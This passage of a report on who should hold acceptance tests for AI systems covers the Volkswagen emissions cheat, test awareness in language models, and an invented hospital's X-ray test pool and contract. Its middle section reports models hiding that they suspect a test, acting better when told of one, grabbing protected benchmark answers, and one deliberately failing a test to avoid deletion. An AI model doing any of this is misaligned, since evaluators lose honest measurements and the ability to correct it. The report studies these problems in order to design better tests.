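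Secrecy can also cause wrong decisions. In Braverman and Garg's example, suppose the tester raises the pass mark to 52 without telling anyone. People at 50 and 51 think they are safe, do nothing and fail, although both deserve to pass. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error that comes from hiding a rule the "price of opacity", which in this example is two wrong decisions. The paper also gives a condition under which this price is always above zero, and recommends openness in that case.

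People can still game a hidden rule if they learn about it from past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who respond to an average of earlier rules, where a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly old rules fade from the average. Hiding the current rule can multiply the guaranteed limit on the tester's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. This is a worst case, so the usual harm may be much smaller.

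The strongest reason for openness is that some effort to score well produces real improvement. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm that screens job applicants with an algorithm. Publishing the algorithm makes one of its signals less informative, because applicants can imitate that signal. But it may also lead more of the able applicants to invest in education, which makes them more productive. Under some conditions the firm gains more from this than it loses.

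The disagreement is largely about what developers do with the information. If a regulator publishes that a program must detect appendicitis in children, a developer may collect more children's scans, which benefits patients. Publishing that graders prefer long answers would help developers raise their scores without helping patients. A holder can reasonably publish the abilities it wants developers to work on and hide details that help only with the score, as long as a developer that fails can still get an independent review of the scoring.

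### Volkswagen's emissions tests

The Volkswagen case shows how a product can pass a regulator's test by detecting it. From the 2009 model year to 2015, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. The test ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds. The software used signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and whether the steering wheel moved.

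During the test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. About 11 million cars worldwide had software that did this.

Keeping the sequence of speeds secret would have made the test harder to recognise, but the cars could still have detected it because the steering wheel did not turn. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults until September 2015, when it admitted the deception to regulators who were refusing to approve its next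 models.

That month the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, but did not say what they would be. The European Union had begun work on a road test before the scandal, and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars from September 2019. In the test, a car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways.

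The EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later 1.43 times. A diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could therefore emit 168 milligrams, and later about 114. Since September 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. A carmaker could still tune its cars to the range of temperatures and altitudes the road test covers, but that range includes much of ordinary driving.

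### AI models that suspect a test

A language model can suspect that it is being tested without being programmed to. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model may have considered this without believing it, and even believing it would not prove that the model behaved differently.

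Other models also notice tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and got hold of the protected answers.

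A tester cannot rely on a model to disclose when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a UK government test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Evidence about how test awareness affects behaviour is less consistent. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

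*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to reveal an effect, and peralice calls it very tentative.

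In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite gap, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps.

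A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a standard amount. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 5% of real tasks, the test will measure a rate of about 1.4%, while the real rate is about 9.6%. The model would pass if the limit were 2%. For a model like those Hsu and Arnesen studied, the error would go the other way, and a well-behaved model might fail.

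A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and keeping the questions secret does not solve this, because a question nobody has seen before can still look like a test question. Changing who holds the questions does not solve it either. AISI had private scenarios and no product to sell, but it still could not rule out that models in its sabotage tests behaved differently because they knew they were being watched. The score is still evidence of how a model behaves under test conditions, but the model may not behave the same way in real use.

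The problem affects some acceptance tests much more than others. Aidoc's program does not reason about why it has received a scan. A general model may recognize a mathematics test, but it still has to solve the problems to score well. It could, however, hide an ability, which matters when a high score would bring restrictions. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion.

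The nearest equivalent of a road test is to check how the system behaves in real use, with users' permission or with private details removed. OpenAI has started tracking the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. The developer has the most records of real use, and a buyer has its own. A regulator or other outside validator would have to obtain these records, and should choose which ones to inspect so that the developer can't select only the reassuring ones.

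### How the three kinds of holder compare

In this table, E marks an entry that rests on a documented case or measurement, and R marks one that rests on reasoning.

| Kind of gaming | Developer holds the test | Validator or buyer holds the test | Regulator holds the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on imitations | Can use the real questions; China's standard does not require separate banks for tuning and testing (E) | Possible; Arena data greatly improved a model on a related test (E) | Possible if the published specification is detailed (R) |
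| Tuning for the scoring method | Can also choose the method; OpenAI's length adjustment reversed a ranking (E) | Llama 4's Arena entry was tuned to please voters (E) | Possible if the scoring rewards style (R) |
| Submitting a special version | Outsiders can't easily check which version ran (R) | Meta did this on Chatbot Arena (E); a buyer can test the product it receives (R) | Harder if the regulator can test products already on sale, as the EU does with cars (R) |
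| Choosing the test | Can mix results from different models, as LeCun described (E) | Can shop around, as banks did for credit ratings (E); cannot choose a buyer's own test (R) | Little choice if one test is compulsory (R) |
| Recognising the test | Six models behaved differently in OpenAI's tests and in real use (E) | One model took far fewer shortcuts when told of a test (E, tentative) | A model often suspected AISI's test, but the effect on its behaviour is unknown (E) |

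Tests held by regulators have the fewest documented failures, but this is weak evidence in favour of regulators holding them. Few regulators hold tests for general-purpose AI, and those that do publish little about them, so developers have had fewer chances to game these tests and outsiders have had fewer chances to notice.

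## Choosing the holder: a worked case

The hospital group in this case and its suppliers, prices and test results are invented. The group runs five hospitals that take 200,000 chest X-rays a year. It wants software that examines each X-ray and drafts a report for a radiologist to correct and sign. Three companies offer such software, and the winner will update its product every quarter. The group needs a test for the first purchase and for each update, and has to decide who should hold it.

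Real products of this kind are getting close to the market. In June Aidoc (2026) announced that its report-drafting software had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, which can speed up review but is not permission to sell. Harrison.ai announced the same designation in November. Suppose the FDA has since cleared all three products in the invented case.

### Five questions

The group asks about harm first, because the answer determines how much independence is worth paying for.

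| Question | Points to the developer | Points to the buyer or another validator | Points to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm follows from a wrong pass? | Little, and users soon notice | Serious harm to the buyer or the people it serves | Serious harm to people far beyond any one buyer |
| Who can obtain realistic items? | Only the developer has records of use | The buyer has its own cases | Only the state may hold the material |
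| Who can compel access? | Nobody outside the company | A buyer that can refuse to sign | Only a body with legal power |
| Who can afford renewal? | Only the developer | A large buyer, or several together | Nobody without public money |
| Who must be able to challenge the result? | The developer's own staff | The supplier and the buyer | The public |

Suppose a draft counts as right if it includes every finding that would change the patient's treatment and invents none. The group wants software that is right 86% of the time and would regret buying software that is right 80% of the time. Over 50,000 X-rays a quarter, the less accurate software would produce 3,000 more faulty drafts. If radiologists catch 95% of them, 150 more faulty reports would still reach patients' doctors.

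The suppliers' own figures can't show whether that risk is acceptable. For example, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that, in internal tests, the company's drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That is encouraging, but the announcement does not report how many abnormalities the drafts missed or whether radiologists overlook more when a draft omits something.

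Wrongly failing a product does less damage than wrongly passing one. If the group wrongly rejects an update, it keeps the old version for another quarter, and if it wrongly rejects all three products, it loses some working time. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that AI drafts made documentation 15.5% more efficient, with no loss of accuracy. The group therefore wants a strict test that the supplier does not hold. If the software only drafted appointment reminders, the supplier's own test and an honest log of attempts would probably be enough.

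The group has plenty of realistic test items. RSNA, a society of radiologists, describes model performance as "highly context-dependent", which is a good reason to test on the group's own patients. Big hospital networks have more than enough cases. Yale's network does over 700,000 radiology exams a year, according to AuntMinnie's *Rad AI inks deal to deploy AI reporting across Yale's imaging network* (2026).

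Once the winning product is installed, however, it will process nearly every new X-ray. If the supplier also receives the signed reports, it will have both the X-rays and something close to the correct answers for any test built from them. The group therefore picks 2% of patients at random and keeps their X-rays away from the software. Radiologists report on these X-rays unaided, which gives the group about 4,000 new ones a year for future tests.

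For software that marks abnormalities, the FDA suggests taking consecutive cases from each site and reporting separately on a set enriched with difficult cases. The group can do the same. If one X-ray in 200 shows a collapsed lung, a test of 1,000 consecutive X-rays would include only about five collapsed lungs, so the group needs a separate set of X-rays showing dangerous conditions, with its own minimum score.

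The group can make the suppliers grant access only before it signs, while they still want the sale. The law school that nearly accepted a ban on any "test or review" could have lost its chance to get access. The FDA has more power, but may not examine each update. In April 2026 it refused to exempt some radiology AI from review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists variable performance and the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency pointed companies to predetermined change control plans instead. An update that follows such a plan needs no new application, so the group may be the only outsider that tests it.

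Whether the group can afford to renew the test depends on its size, which the next part works out. A supplier that challenges a fail and radiologists who distrust a pass both need someone other than the buyer to review the result. The answers so far suggest that the buyer should hold the test, with an outside validator to check the buyer's conduct.

### The size and price of the pool

The group sets the pass mark at 83% before seeing any demonstration. That is halfway between the score of a product it wants and the score of one it would regret. Ho and colleagues describe how American agencies, once their budgets depended on performance targets, learned to choose ones they could reliably meet. A department that already prefers a product might likewise choose a pass mark that the product can meet.

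With 1,000 items, a system with a true rate of 80% passes about 0.9% of the time, or 1.8% with one retake on a fresh form. A system at 86% fails about 0.3% of the time. The test is much less reliable near the pass mark, since a system at 82% passes about one time in five. Each quarterly update adds another chance for a mistake. If all eight updates in two years had a true rate of 80%, the chance that at least one passed would be about 7%, even without retakes.

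The group plans ten sittings over two years: one for all three candidates together, eight for updates and one spare for a retake. Each sitting uses 1,000 items, so if the group uses each item at most twice, it needs 10 × 1,000 / 2 = 5,000 items. Using items twice is reasonable only because the group runs the software on its own computers with no outside connection. If the X-rays went to a supplier's servers, the group should use each item only once and would need 10,000. A supplier that refused to hand over its model might accept an enclave instead.

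The price per item is an assumption, and a real buyer should time a trial batch before setting a budget. If three radiologists each spend 10 minutes on an X-ray at $250 an hour, their time costs $125. Another $25 for removing personal details and settling disagreements brings the total to $150 per item. If one X-ray in ten is too ambiguous to use, the group has to process about 5,560 to get 5,000, at a cost of roughly $830,000. The pool would cost about $420,000 at $75 per item and about $1.7 million at $300. The separate set of dangerous conditions would add to this.

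Somebody also has to grade the 12,000 drafts that the ten sittings produce, a total that reflects three products taking the first sitting. At five minutes per draft, radiologists would need 1,000 hours and cost $250,000. An AI grader is cheaper, but its mistakes can change the result. If it wrongly accepts 15% of faulty drafts, a system with a true rate of 80% will score 83% on average.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside testers. The guidance recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. If radiologists check 200 drafts for each product or update tested, the checks cost about $50,000 in total. The pool and the checks together then cost about $880,000, or $2.20 for each X-ray the group takes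 in two years. That seems affordable for a group this size, although the outside validator's fee is extra.

The network's guidance also requires the same grading for every system, but allows settings such as prompts to differ when the aim is to see each system at its best. The group lets each supplier configure its product as it would for daily use, then freezes the settings. The guidance builds on an earlier draft, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until March 2026. It does not cover building a new test, which the group has to do. A later NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests.

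### Dividing the set

The group owns all 5,000 items. Its test office, which reports to the finance director, not the radiology department, holds 2,500, and a university testing centre that earns nothing from the suppliers holds the other 2,500. Each form contains 500 items from each half. ISED likewise considers impartial third parties well suited to withholding test data from release.

Suppose someone at the hospital leaks the group's entire half, and a system with a true rate of 80% answers every leaked item correctly. It scores 90% overall and passes easily, but scores 100% on the leaked half and 80% on the other. Without a leak, a gap of more than 6 points would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for a system at 86%. Under the agreement, a gap that large is therefore grounds for a new form, drawn only from the half with the lower score.

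This check would usually miss small leaks. If a fifth of one half leaked, the same system would average 82% overall and pass about 20% of the time, with a gap of only about 4 points between the halves.

Dividing the set is worthwhile here because the buyer has the best cases, but its staff may want a particular product to win. With a form of only 300 items, the gap between the halves would have a standard error of about 4 points, so it would reveal very little. A small buyer would do better to give the whole set to one trusted holder.

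The suppliers hold none of the live items. Each gets 200 practice X-rays to fix technical problems and remains responsible for its own testing. The FDA holds nothing either, but the group may send it any result that suggests a danger to patients.

### The agreement

All three suppliers sign the test terms before the first sitting, and the winner's licence repeats them. The table compares these terms with a real agreement, NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement* for the ARIA research programme, in which people try out chatbots.

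| Clause | The invented hospital agreement | NIST's ARIA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The group owns the items, answers and scores; the supplier owns its software | The developer may go on using and distributing the software it shares |
| Access to questions and answers | Only the two holders, their graders and an appeal reviewer | The questions go to the developer's servers |
| Logging | The holders log every run and every opening of the test files; the supplier keeps no copies | Both sides may record the conversations |
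| Attempts | One per version, plus one retake in two years | No limit |
| Funding disclosure | The group pays the university a fixed fee; both disclose any income from suppliers | No clause |
| Publication | The group may publish every score, including fails | NIST may publish anonymised logs and results; the developer may not imply government endorsement |
| Retirement | An item retires after two uses, or at once if it leaks | No rule for questions; NIST deletes the developer's software within 60 days of the project's end, apart from one copy for its records |
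| Breach | Training on test items cancels the pass, and the supplier pays for replacements | Either side can leave with 30 days' notice |
| Appeal | An independent radiologist reviews disputed items within 20 working days | No clause |

ARIA's agreement states that the programme is exploratory and does not test systems for certification, which probably explains most of the gaps. A hospital that copied it would have a serious problem, because the agreement restricts what developers may release from the recorded conversations but does not forbid them to train on the questions. It is still worth copying the technical rule that the software must return to the same starting state for each session and must not adapt between sessions, so that nothing it picks up from one test case can affect another.

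American federal purchasing rules are another useful model. Ho and colleagues explain that these rules require contractors to keep evidence that a product meets the contract's quality requirements and to hand it over when asked. The group adds a similar duty for suppliers to explain what changed in each update.

The breach clause sets a minimum payment of $150,000, the cost of replacing one leaked form of 1,000 items at $150 each. Proving that a supplier trained on the items would still be difficult, so the clause on logging matters more in practice.

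At the first sitting, product A scores 87.1%, B 85.8% and C 81.2%. C's supplier appeals. The independent radiologist reads every item that C got wrong and an equal number that it got right, and finds nine wrong answers in the key. The group rescores all three products, and C rises to 81.9% but still fails.

A and B remain 1.3 points apart. The standard error of that difference is up to about 1.6 points, so the test gives no good reason to prefer A. The group therefore tries both in daily work, with drafts on randomly chosen days and none on others. This is worth doing because people can like a tool that doesn't save them time. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Colorado where reviewers liked an AI tool for processing unemployment claims but did not work faster with it. In the hospital trial, B saves as much time as A and costs less, so the group signs with B.

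### Changing one fact

Suppose the buyer is a small radiology firm that takes 8,000 X-rays a year. The same test would cost about $55 per X-ray, more than the firm can afford. It needs a validator that tests products for many buyers, and it can check the validator's result on 100 of its own X-rays. At a true rate of 83%, that check has a standard error of 3.8 points. It would reveal a product that fails badly on the firm's scanner, but not one that performs slightly worse than expected.

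A public laboratory may eventually fill this role. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which organisations supply private data and NIST tests AI models on it. NIST's *FAQs* explain that data providers get careful measurements without running the test themselves. But the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) limits the first phase to a very small number of new tests. The *AITE Overview* lists three so far, with between 641 and 10,000 items each, and none involves X-rays. For now the small firm would have to join other clinics in hiring a validator.

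Suppose the original group treats soldiers, and its X-rays would reveal where a secret unit had been fighting. The university could no longer hold half of the set, and NIST's programme accepts only unclassified data. A government laboratory with cleared staff should hold all of it and run the test. The publication clause would change so that the laboratory published only a general description of the set, as ISED advises for dangerous material, and shared more only with recipients it had vetted. The supplier would keep its right of appeal, but the reviewer would need a security clearance.

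Finally, suppose no regulator reviews the product. This could happen if the software never looks at the X-ray and only turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a recommended diagnosis. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the FDA's January 2026 guidance leaves some software like this outside the agency's medical device rules. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey that such a tool could still make a wrong recommendation that the doctor doesn't catch.

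The hospital group would still hold half of the test, but only its contract would now force the supplier to take the test. A contract also protects only the hospital that signs it. Other buyers would learn of a failure only if the group published it, so the publication clause would be the one to insist on, even at a higher price. The test would be cheaper to run, because checking a page of written findings might take a radiologist five minutes instead of ten.
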